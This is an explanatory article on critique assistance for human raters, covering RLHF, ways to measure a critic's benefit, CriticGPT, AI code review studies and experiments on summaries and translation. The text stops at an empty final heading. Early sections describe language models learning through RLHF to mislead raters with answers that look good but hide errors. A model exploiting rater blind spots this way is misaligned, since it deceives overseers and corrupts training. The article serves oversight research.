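# Critique assistance for human raters beyond code: summaries, mathematics and open-ended answers

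## What critique assistance is and how its benefit is measured

Critique assistance is a way of helping people judge the output of an AI system. A second model, the critic, reads a question and an answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer, and a person reads that critique while rating the answer. Developers of large language models are interested in the method because they train their models partly on human ratings, and raters overlook errors. The best-known gain dates from 2024, when researchers at OpenAI tested critics on computer code. Errors are less clear-cut in summaries, proofs, expert answers, advice and argument than in code, where a bug is either real or not.

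### How a missed error earns a reward

Raters' judgements enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rely on it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes people's preferences as a proxy for that formula.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard loop. A rater, meaning a person whom the developer pays to judge outputs, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a network that assigns a number r to any answer. For a question x and answers y₁ and y₂, the reward model predicts the rater's choice like this:

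P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores.

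Suppose y₁ contains an error, and the rater misses it and picks y₁ for its confident tone. The fit then raises r for y₁ and for similar answers. A comparison records a single bit and no explanation, so nothing in the data marks the error as something to avoid.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. R* is what the developer wants, such as correctness as judged by experts with no time limit. R-human is what individual raters report under time pressure. R-train is an automatic stand-in that developers derive from R-human and optimise against. Because R-train inherits the raters' weaknesses, an answer can score higher on R-train and R-human without improving on R*. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that models may learn to give outputs that look good but contain errors "we systematically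 fail to notice".

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) observe in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that errors from occasional carelessness are noise that averages out with enough data. A blind spot that most raters share produces systematic errors, which the reward model learns as if they were preferences.

### One assisted rating, step by step

Two OpenAI studies show the procedure most fully. Saunders and colleagues studied summaries, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues studied code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

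The rater first receives a question, an answer and any source material. In the summary study, the rater received a passage, a request to summarise one aspect of it, and a summary.

Here, a critique is the critic's whole text, and an objection is each flaw it claims. Saunders and colleagues call each objection a critique, so their "8 critiques" are eight objections. They sampled eight objections per summary, dropped the duplicates, and sorted the rest by the critic's own estimate of how helpful each one was. Raters could also see that estimate. The critic in the code study instead quotes part of the answer and comments on it.

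The rater then decides about each objection. Some are false objections, which point to no real flaw and which the papers call hallucinated bugs or problems. Others are nitpicks, which are true but too minor to matter. In the summary study, a "use" button copied an objection into the rater's own list, where the rater could edit it. McAleese and colleagues instead gave raters a form already filled in with the critique, and raters kept, reworded or deleted each comment. An objection the rater never examined would therefore stay in the form, whereas in the summary study it would be left out of the list. Under both designs, raters could add flaws of their own.

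The rater's last step is to give a verdict, by marking an answer right or wrong, judging it better or worse than another, or giving it a score. Saunders and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 7, with 7 for a perfect answer, and a severity label on every objection, from minor to critical. In the standard loop only the verdict trains the reward model, but many experiments examine the step before it. In the main code experiments, for example, the assisted contractors produced critiques, which other contractors graded.

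Critics are one of several ways to help raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "rater assistance", which also covers assistants that automate part of the work, for example by searching the web for evidence. Findings about showing raters search results or a verdict are, on their own, weak evidence about the effect of showing them a critic's objections.

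### More flaws found, wrong verdict

An invented example shows why the step before the verdict can mislead. A town council's forty-page report on its library says on page 31 that the council postponed its vote on closure. Summary A gets this right but misspells the chair's name, omits the running costs and repeats a point. Summary B reads smoothly but wrongly states that the council voted to close the library.

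A rater working alone skims the report, comes across page 31, notes one flaw, the false vote in B, and correctly prefers A. With a critic, she receives four objections, three about the blemishes in A and one about a vague phrase in B. She checks each one against the report and finds that all four are true, but this leaves her no time for page 31. She now counts three flaws in A and one in B, so she wrongly prefers B, even though she has found more real flaws than she did alone.

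### Six measures

The simplest measure is the number of flaws that raters find with and without help. Saunders and colleagues first tried asking raters to compare answers, but found that harder to work with. They chose the task of finding flaws partly because they expected it to show an effect most easily. The library rater does very well on this measure, but so would a rater who accepted every false objection on the screen. Saunders and colleagues point out that the count alone doesn't distinguish a valid objection to a poor answer from a misleading objection to a good one. Severity labels reduce this problem, but the rater who assigns them may have been misled.

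One remedy is to plant flaws, which means inserting errors on purpose so that the experimenters know what there is to find, and to measure the share that raters catch. Saunders and colleagues had writers produce deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. The writers then checked whether raters had found it. McAleese and colleagues had contractors edit bugs into model-written code and describe each one as if they had caught it in code review. Graders then marked, on a seven-point scale, whether a critique included that particular bug.

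Planting errors settles which flaw counts, but it has drawbacks. People insert errors unlike the ones models make, which McAleese and colleagues list among the main limitations of their study. Their contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so the set is harder than a rater's ordinary work. If every answer in an experiment has a planted flaw, the experiment can't measure the harm that false objections do when an answer is sound, and a rater who rejected everything would score perfectly. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) avoids this last problem by including both long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct and others with expert notes on the specific error. The solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban.

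A critique is complete if it leaves out nothing important. The graders in the code study rated this directly, again on a seven-point scale, by judging whether the critique missed any clear and severe problem. Graders can only mark down omissions they know about. In the library case, a grader who had not read page 31 would give the critic full marks for completeness.

Other researchers score completeness against a list that people wrote. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) defines precision as the share of a critique's claims that match the human reference, and recall as the share of the reference that the critique covers. Combining the two gives a figure called F1. *EnGRICH* (2026) computes it as

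F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where a is the number of claims in the critique, h the number of items on the human checklist, and M the total strength of the matches between them. A critique with six claims, three of which fully match a checklist of four, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.6. The trouble is that a real flaw which the human authors of the checklist overlooked counts against the critic exactly as a false objection does, and finding what people overlook is the reason for having a critic. Models also do much of the scoring, GPT-5.5 in the case of *EnGRICH*, and models have tastes of their own as judges: *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a test of critics that work with images as well as text, warns that its judge model tended to favour longer critiques.

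Critique length complicates any measure of this kind, because a longer list of criticisms is more likely to include the flaw that matters but also more likely to include nitpicks or invented problems. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked about nitpicks and "fake problems" separately, and they compare the trade-off to the one between precision and recall.

The fourth measure is preference between critiques. In the code study, graders saw four critiques of the same answer side by side, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each, and rated them overall. The researchers converted these preferences into Elo scores, in which the chance of preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A lead of 100 points means that graders prefer A about 64% of the time. Style influences these preferences, and McAleese and colleagues warn that they may make the models look better than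 they are. A more basic limit is that graders judge the critique itself, so their preferences don't show what a rater concluded from it.

Comparing the scores that raters give with and without help comes closer to measuring the effect on their verdict. If raters with a critic give an average of 4.5 out of 7 and raters without one give 5.5 (invented figures), the critic has affected the scores. The difference does not show which average is more accurate, because that depends on how good the answers were, and nitpicking lowers scores too.

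Verdict accuracy is how often the verdict matches a reference answer known to be reliable. The reference may come from a test suite, from experts without a deadline, or from high-quality raters who label each sentence accurate or inaccurate, as in the work of Jain and colleagues. McAleese and colleagues tried the measure in a side experiment, where raters had to pick which of two programs passed its tests. Wen and colleagues add a useful second measure, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right.

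Accuracy is the measure closest to what training uses, but an average can hide harm. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Google DeepMind researcher Sophie Bridgers described how overall accuracy can rise even though raters do worse than they would have alone on the cases where the assistant is wrong. The experimenter sees this only by separating those cases from the ones where the assistant is right. As an invented example, suppose the assistant is right about 80 of 100 answers, and raters without help score 70% on both those 80 and the other 20. If help raises their accuracy to 85% on the 80 but lowers it to 40% on the 20, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, even though raters do much worse on the cases that most needed a human check. Jain and colleagues call this harm from wrong assistance over-reliance, and they call it under-reliance when raters get an answer wrong although the assistant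 had it right.

Over-reliance can become deference, which means accepting the model's view without checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that researchers should compare any form of oversight with plain deference to the model. In the example above, a rater who always adopted the assistant's view would be right on 80 answers out of 100, compared with 76 for the assisted raters. Assistance did improve the raters' accuracy by six points, but the developer would have done better on average by using the assistant's view without a rater.

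Headroom, the share of errors that unassisted raters miss, limits how much critique assistance can help. If raters working alone already catch nine errors in ten, even a perfect critic can help them catch only one more.

### Crisp flaws

McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because they regard it as "crisp", meaning that graders can tell more easily than in open-ended conversation whether a claimed problem is real and important. A crisp flaw is one that competent people agree is real once someone points it out.

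Suppose a program should send a reminder to each of ten customers, but its loop stops after nine. If a critique points out this off-by-one bug, anyone who doubts it can run the program and count the messages.

A proof might claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n but cover only even n. Any reader who knows school algebra can see that the odd numbers are missing once someone points it out. The flaw is clear even though the claim is true, so a rater should answer no if asked whether the proof is complete and yes if asked whether the claim holds.

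An essay argues that a city should abolish bus fares, and its main support is one town where passenger numbers rose after the town did so. The critic objects that a single town is weak evidence. One careful reader thinks this objection defeats the argument, while another thinks the town fairly illustrates a point that the essay supports in other ways. The readers agree on the facts, so further checking won't settle their disagreement.

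Whether a flaw is crisp doesn't depend on whether it is in code. The false vote in the library summary is as crisp as any bug, since page 31 settles it, while "the summary leaves out something important" is closer to the essay. Crisp flaws can still be hard to find. An expert may need an afternoon to spot a missing case that takes a minute to confirm, and critics are most useful for flaws like this. Saunders and colleagues say a key assumption of the approach is that judging the help is simpler than judging the answer, and they expect it to fail in some cases. An answer about how to solve climate change may raise objections about economics that are as hard to judge as the answer itself, and on matters of taste, where raters want different things, there may be no answer to which nobody objects.

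The question is whether the gain that critics brought on code also appears in tasks where flaws are less clear-cut, and whether it extends to raters' verdicts. Researchers have not formed organised camps on this question. The views below come from what individual authors wrote, sometimes in a list of limitations, and the same authors can give arguments for more than one view. For example, Saunders and colleagues offered their study as a proof of concept for critique assistance and raised several of the strongest doubts about it in the same paper.

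## The result in code that the question starts from

In June 2024 OpenAI reported the best-known success of critique assistance. McAleese and colleagues had trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find errors in Python code written by ChatGPT, and raters who worked with it wrote more complete critiques than raters who worked alone. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, reports that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That 60% is how often other raters preferred the critique an assisted rater had written, not how often assisted raters judged the code correctly. The researchers measured that accuracy in a side experiment on harder programs and found no significant gain.

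### Training a critic on planted bugs

The researchers used questions and answers that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. They kept answers that were at least half Python by line count and discarded everything in them except the largest block of code. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT they compared it with started from the same GPT-4 model. CriticGPT then went through similar RLHF training, except that people ranked critiques instead of answers.

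Ranking critiques is hard for a rater who doesn't know what is wrong with the code. A critique may make an obscure claim that she can't check or miss a serious bug that she hasn't noticed either, and many answers contain no serious error. McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by having each rater plant a bug in code and then rank four critiques of it. Models wrote three of the critiques. The fourth, the "gold critique", consisted of the rater's own explanations of what she had planted. Since she knew where the bug was, she could easily tell which critiques had caught it. Raters tended to mark their own explanations more generously than independent graders did, but they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or more complete.

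Raters tested their bugs on a critic model, which the researchers updated twice during the months of data collection. Many of the later bugs therefore had to get past an early CriticGPT instead of plain ChatGPT. As a further check, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, and small models struggled with the task.

The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model that scores critiques. They then optimised the critic against it with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model in small steps towards higher-scoring outputs. Critics trained only on unaltered code, without planted bugs, did much worse with the same amount of computation, though GPT-4 rather than human graders judged that comparison. The researchers roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would need about thirty times as much computation in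 pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of text, to catch as many planted bugs as the trained critic.

The last step takes place when the critic is in use. The researchers wanted to be able to choose the balance between completeness and false objections without training the critic again, and they did this with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. The search forces the critic to begin a new quotation from the code, which it then has to comment on, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces a new quotation after each of those two, samples four continuations of each, and again keeps the best two. Four rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and the search returns the one with the highest value of

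reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a number that the researchers set. Suppose that a short critique scores 1.0 with two passages and a long one scores 0.7 with five (invented figures). With λ at 0.05 the short critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95. With λ at 0.2 the long one wins by 1.7 to 1.4. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave critiques with an average of two to five quoted passages, and used the setting that gave four for most of their results.

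In one of the paper's samples, the task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly objected that a user could get around this by giving another directory a similar name, since a file in /safedir_old would pass the check. CriticGPT also objected that the code opens files only for reading, though nobody had asked for write access. McAleese and colleagues comment that the critic caught a security vulnerability but overstated the other issues.

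### What raters gained

The raters came from the pool of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of around fifty minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up in reference manuals. They could also decline a task, which they did 4% of the time, usually because the task was broken or not in English. Assisted raters did the same job with CriticGPT's comments already in the form. They often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

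The researchers tested on code with planted bugs and on code with natural errors, which ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had marked down with a clear explanation. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. On code with planted bugs, graders preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT caught many more bugs than raters did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this first to raters making fewer comments when they worked alone, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and last to the difficulty of some bugs.

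The natural errors gave closer results:

| Critiques compared | How often graders preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone against an unassisted rater | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 |
| Rater with CriticGPT against an unassisted rater | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as a 95% one, so the 95% interval for assisted raters is roughly 56% to 65%, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the preference. The table also clarifies the "63%" in accounts of CriticGPT, which refers to the critic against human raters in the paper's abstract and to the critic against ChatGPT in OpenAI's announcement.

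Graders preferred critiques from both assisted raters and CriticGPT alone to those from unassisted raters, and the preference was no stronger for assisted raters. Assisted critiques were much more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The raters contributed by removing bad objections. People working alone made the fewest false objections and nitpicks, followed by assisted raters, CriticGPT and then ChatGPT. CriticGPT made many more than people working alone.

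The assisted raters, by removing objections, did better than CriticGPT could at any setting of λ. Adjusting λ can reduce CriticGPT's false objections only by making its critiques less complete, but the assisted raters made fewer false objections while being about as complete. They still let through more false objections than people produce unaided. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing the critic's hallucinations.

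All the code in both test sets had a known error, so these experiments can't show what harm false objections do when the code is sound. The natural errors were also ones that a previous rater had caught, so they left out the errors raters miss, where a critic is needed most. The programs were short, and none involved searching a project with many files. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs that spread over many lines and are hard to pinpoint.

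### No help in choosing the correct program

McAleese and colleagues assumed for most of their work that raters who catch more problems also give better training labels. In an appendix, they describe an attempt to measure raters' verdicts directly. They used competition programming problems, which come with test suites that determine whether a program is correct. They sampled ChatGPT's solutions to hard problems repeatedly until they had pairs in which one program passed its tests and the other failed. Raters from the same pool saw a pair, with a critique of each program, and had 20 minutes to say which one was correct without running the code.

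In the researchers' plot, raters with critiques did slightly better than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The raters had room to improve, since their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the cause was an imbalance in computation. They needed problems that would challenge a rater for 20 minutes, which meant problems that ChatGPT rarely solved, so they sampled many solutions to each. The critic got one attempt at a critique. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 500 tries (an invented figure). The critic then has one try at explaining why a plausible program fails, on a problem that the same kind of model gets wrong 499 times out of 500. They report that the critics could not spot the bugs in these programs, and that they did not study in any depth whether more computation for the critic would have changed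 this.

If that explanation is right, the experiment shows little about what raters do with a good critique, because they rarely had one. It also differed from the main experiments in that the critic was an early, GPT-4-sized version that ran without the search procedure, and raters had less than half the time they typically spent on a critique. The null result therefore does not prove that finding more flaws fails to improve verdicts, but the only direct test of verdicts in the CriticGPT study provides no evidence that it does. McAleese and colleagues thought the setting could become informative once critics were more capable.

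### Code review since 2024

Critics have become much better at finding bugs since then, but evidence that they make people better judges of code has grown far more slowly. Most of it comes from code review, in which software engineers check a colleague's proposed change (a pull request) before it enters the shared code. These engineers don't produce training data as raters do, but they do much the same work.

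OpenAI has moved on from CriticGPT. In 2024 the company said it was beginning to build similar models into its rating pipeline. Maja Trębacz, who devised CriticGPT's search procedure, writes with Arnesen and colleagues in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT was made for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their new reviewer is a version of OpenAI's coding model that can read the whole project and run code. In human evaluations, this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms.

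The balance between completeness and false objections has also shifted. Trębacz and colleagues accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs so that engineers can trust what it does report. A comment is worth making, on their account, if it has a high value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where the C terms are the cost that a real finding saves, the cost of checking the comment, and the harm of a false alarm. Say that a comment about a crash is 70% likely to be right, would save 30 minutes, takes 5 minutes to check and wastes 10 more if it is false. Its value is 21 − 5 − 3 = 13 minutes. A remark about a misspelt comment that is 95% likely to be right but saves one minute has a value of about −4.5 on the same costs. (The figures are invented.) So a nitpick can do harm even when it is true, simply because someone has to read it.

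Engineers respond to this reviewer's comments with a code change 52.7% of the time, so they find many of the comments worth acting on. The rate doesn't count bugs that both they and the reviewer missed, and it depends on the reviewer and the workplace. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, developers adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than of human reviewers' suggestions.

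The rate in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) measures how often developers adopted suggested code, while OpenAI's measures how often comments led to any change, so the two are not directly comparable.

Trębacz and colleagues also return to the imbalance that may have spoiled the competition experiment. They varied how much computation the reviewer could use, and it found a large share of the serious issues in their test set even with a small fraction of the computation used to generate the code. Checking code can therefore take less computation than writing it. But an earlier review model had raised every issue in the test set, and people had then confirmed them, whereas the competition programs were hard because critics could not find their bugs. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code when it had less computation to use.

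*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of progress. It tested critics without human involvement on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request introduced a bug that developers later confirmed. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs, and the rest were found only after the change was merged. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, named the bug in its top five comments 47.7% of the time. By July, Claude Opus 5 did so 71.9% of the time. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the project. The benchmark measures whether a critic finds the known bug, and doesn't penalise false objections.

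Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the best critic together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, though no reviewer in the study saw a critique. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs by construction, and the critic caught 64.2% of the other half, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642. The estimate assumes that reviewers would still find every bug they found alone and would accept every correct objection from the critic.

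A controlled experiment from late 2024 gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and some were outright bugs. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews. For a third of these they worked alone, and for another third they started from a GPT-4 review that they could edit. Both groups reported a median of 50% of the planted issues. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the issues on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. They mostly looked at the lines GPT-4 had commented on, whereas developers working alone spread their attention more widely.

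The assisted developers reported more issues overall, an average of 11.8 per review against 7.7, but two outside developers rated the extra issues from GPT-4 as less severe than the planted ones. The help also saved no time. This result is weaker than CriticGPT's, perhaps because the critics differed. CriticGPT had trained on planted bugs and caught far more of them than people did, while GPT-4 worked from a one-line prompt and found fewer planted issues than developers found alone. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain.

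Later studies with people mostly measure something other than accuracy. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, gave 34 people with programming experience a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject a change. When the recommendation came with reasons, participants followed it 89% of the time. They followed it less often when it came with both reasons and detailed explanations attached to the lines of code, and least often when they saw only the recommendation. The study had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the advice improved anyone's decisions. A recommended verdict also encourages deference more directly than a list of objections does.

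Workplace data suggest that the effort of checking AI output limits how much it helps. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a different kind of help, in which reviewers saw model-written patches responding to their comments. Reviews took longer, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches too, and the slowdown went away when the company collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view. Developers in the field experiment of *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) still generally preferred AI-led reviews, though some worried that false alarms would distract them from real issues. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI review found it no easier to keep up with the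 volume of pull requests.

The largest study to address quality, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects that moved from human review to review with AI. It reports that the gains in efficiency "do not translate into better review quality". The projects chose when to adopt AI, and their code changed over the same years, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

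None of these later studies repeats OpenAI's comparison of assisted and unassisted raters with a current critic, and none repeats the competition test. The remaining third of the reviews in Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives the best hint of what a stronger critic might do. For these, developers started from a review that the researchers presented as machine-written, which listed every planted issue and nothing else. The developers kept almost all of it, so their final reviews usually included every planted issue. They took as long as developers who worked alone because they still checked each comment against the code. But the list contained no false objections, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have caught one.

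## The view that the gain carries over: summaries and general assistant answers

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that raters checking summaries caught about 50% more flaws when they saw a critic's objections than when they worked alone. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the method to code, but they wanted one that would also work on long, open-ended answers where no test can determine what is right. On this view, code was a convenient place to develop critics, and critics should help wherever checking an objection is easier than finding the flaw.

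### Why the argument does not depend on code

Saunders and colleagues support the view with an analogy from the theory of computation, where checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. A rater without help can reward good answers only if she can check them herself. With a critic she has to check only the objections, and she can follow a simple rule:

accept answer y to question x if there is no objection c for which V(x, y, c) = 1

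Here V(x, y, c) is 1 if the rater checks objection c and agrees that it names a real flaw, and 0 otherwise. The rule works for a summary or a letter as well as for a program. It gives the right verdict if the rater rejects false objections and the critic can produce, for every serious flaw, an objection that the rater can confirm. If the rater fails, good answers get marked down, and if the critic fails, bad answers get through.

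### The experiment on summaries

OpenAI's contractors had written more than 6,000 questions and summaries for about 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles. The researchers fine-tuned one large language model to imitate the contractors at several tasks, including writing summaries, saying whether a summary had flaws, writing critiques and judging whether a critique was helpful. The model that critiqued the summaries had therefore also written some of them.

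The experiment used passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than those used in training, because the researchers expected the critic to make more difference there. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, an honest one by a contractor, and a misleading one by the same contractor with a planted flaw meant to be hard to spot. Raters saw each summary either with or without the critic's eight objections, which made six conditions. Six raters who had not seen the passage each took one condition. They had no time limit and were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed and to list as many flaws as they could.

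| Measure | Summaries | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater found at least one flaw | Model-written | 54% | 78% |
| Average score out of 7 | Model-written | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Rater found the planted flaw | Misleading | 27% (± 5) | 45% (± 5) |
| Share of listed objections that were valid | Misleading | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | Misleading | 0.62 (± 0.07) | 0.96 (± 0.09) |

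(The ± figures are one standard error.)

The planted flaws provide the best evidence in the study because there was no doubt about what raters should find. Raters working alone missed 73% of these flaws. The critic reduced this share by 18 percentage points, or about a quarter. The reduction is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

One of the paper's randomly chosen samples shows how the critic helped. A passage described the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. The misleading summary said that the ministry prevents crimes "by the judges and ministry staff", while the honest one had "police service" instead of "judges". The unassisted rater missed this and complained that the summary left out other responsibilities. The critic's objection was that the ministry has no such duty regarding judges, and the assisted rater adopted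 it.

Raters did not become much more gullible. The contractors who had written the misleading summaries also judged the other objections that raters listed, and they accepted nearly the same share whether or not raters had the critic's help. But assisted raters listed more objections, so they also listed more invalid ones. The figures in the table imply a rise from about 0.23 per summary to about 0.39. Saunders and colleagues made this check only on misleading summaries, all of which had a real flaw, so it doesn't show how often the critic led raters to mark down a good one.

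Assisted raters also spent about the same time as raters working alone, and the little extra they did spend went on writing down more flaws. In an earlier trial the researchers varied the number of objections:

| Objections shown | Flaws found per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

Doubling the list from four critiques to eight still helped raters find more flaws and added less than half a minute. A developer who wants to find flaws and pays raters by the hour would find more of them for the same money.

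### Most of the extra flaws were minor omissions

Raters with the critic found more flaws at every level of severity, but the biggest increase was in minor flaws. Most of the critic's objections were that the summary left something out, and with its help raters found modestly more factual errors.

A rater can easily confirm that a summary omits something, but it is harder to judge how much the omission matters, since any summary leaves out most of its source. In another random sample, the model summarised what a passage said about Noël Oakeshott's family and mentioned that she had four children. Six of the critic's eight objections were that the summary left out the children's names or sexes, and the rater marked all six as helpful. A reader who wanted a short answer might not have missed the names.

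A sample on computer programming shows how such objections affect scores. The rater working alone gave the model's summary 7 out of 7. The assisted rater gave it 5 and listed three omissions, one of which was the usual name for a component the summary had described. The assisted rater was right about the omissions, but it is much less clear that 5 is a better score than 7, and the experiment could not settle the question. It also could not show whether the average score became more accurate when it fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Saunders and colleagues are more careful and take the fall only as a sign that the extra flaws changed the raters' sense of the summary's quality.

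In the samples, assisted and unassisted raters each caught a clear factual error that the other missed. In one passage, the narrator finds a co-worker, Mike, dead on a golf course. The honest summary called the place a "court". The unassisted rater gave it full marks, while the assisted rater corrected the error. The model's summary of the same story said the narrator walks to the body, when the narrator actually runs. Only the unassisted rater noticed this, and gave the summary a 4. The assisted rater objected only to unnecessary detail and gave it a 6. These are single ratings by different people, so they prove nothing about averages, but they show that a list of objections doesn't replace reading the passage.

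Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that summaries have no objective standard for checking answers or objections, and that raters agreed with one another only about 75% of the time when ranking either. They also say that the task is not very hard for people, who need up to about ten minutes for it, so there is little room for improvement. Yet raters missed nearly three in four planted flaws. These raters probably had the knowledge they needed but lacked the attention, so the result mainly shows that a critic can help by pointing out where to look.

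The researchers trained the critic only to imitate contractors from the same pool as the raters it was helping, so it was also unlikely to write an objection that no contractor would have written. They describe the arrangement as a way of getting their raters to be more careful.

### Translators with marked errors

A later experiment on machine translation produced a similar pattern with professional raters. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, to rate translations from English. The translators highlighted each error, labelled it minor or major, and scored the translation from 0 to 100. With help, they started from errors highlighted by a GPT-4-based system, which they could delete, change or add to. The system gave no reasons, so its highlights are less than a critique, but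 they serve the main purpose of one by showing where a flaw might be.

Assisted translators marked an average of 1.63 errors per segment (about a sentence), compared with 0.45 for those working alone, and took 52 seconds rather than 58. Their average score was lower, at 76.7 compared with 81.8. The system had marked 1.51 errors per segment, so most of the increase came from its suggestions, as with the summaries.

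Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether translators deferred to the system. They damaged some translations on purpose, in one case by replacing the end of a sentence with nonsense, and left the damage out of the system's highlights. Assisted translators still marked the damage 71% of the time, against 56% for those working alone. They also became more wary of the system after such a case, accepting 73% of its suggestions in the next document compared with 84% in the one before.

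Each translator rated both the damaged and the undamaged version of these translations. Translators working alone gave the undamaged version the higher score 86% of the time, compared with 76% for assisted translators, even though the assisted group had marked the damage more often. Both groups gave damaged versions an average of 52.6, but the assisted group gave undamaged versions an average of 75.8, compared with 79.5 from the unassisted group. The system's highlights on sound text seem to have lowered those scores. The damage was also crude, so the test provides little evidence about subtle errors outside the highlights.

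Zouhar and colleagues found that assisted translators agreed with one another more, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign of higher quality. But two people who start from the same highlights will agree more even if the highlights are wrong.

### The test of verdicts that OpenAI dropped

Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure raters' verdicts, and later settled on measuring their ability to find flaws. In the first approach, raters compared answers with and without critiques to read, and the reference was the combined judgement of five raters working alone. The researchers hoped to show that a single rater would come closer to this reference with critiques than without them.

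Critiques made the comparisons faster. Human-written critiques also made raters significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise. The researchers would have needed far more ratings to see a clear effect, so they dropped the comparison task and counted flaws instead.

The result with human-written objections is probably the most encouraging evidence for this view. It suggests that good enough objections can improve verdicts on prose, and that the main problem in 2022 was the quality of the critic model. In a separate test from the same study, raters found the model's objections helpful substantially less often than those written by people. Critic models have since caught more planted bugs in code than contractors, so a current one might succeed where the 2022 model failed. However, Saunders and colleagues don't report how much the human-written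 objections improved verdicts, or anything that shows whether the improvement would replicate.

If most raters miss a certain kind of flaw, the five reference raters will miss it too, and the test will mark an assisted rater wrong for seeing it. The test can show that help makes a careless rater judge more like a careful group, but it would penalise help that reveals errors the whole group misses, and those errors do the most harm in training.

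Raters who find a flaw don't always lower the score for it, either. In one of the random samples, an assisted rater recorded a critical error in a misleading summary, which said that soldiers had taken a girl's mother when they had taken her father. The rater then gave the summary 7 out of 7, the score for a perfect answer, though this may have been a misclick. The unassisted rater found the same error and gave the summary 5.

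### What a model can detect and what it can explain

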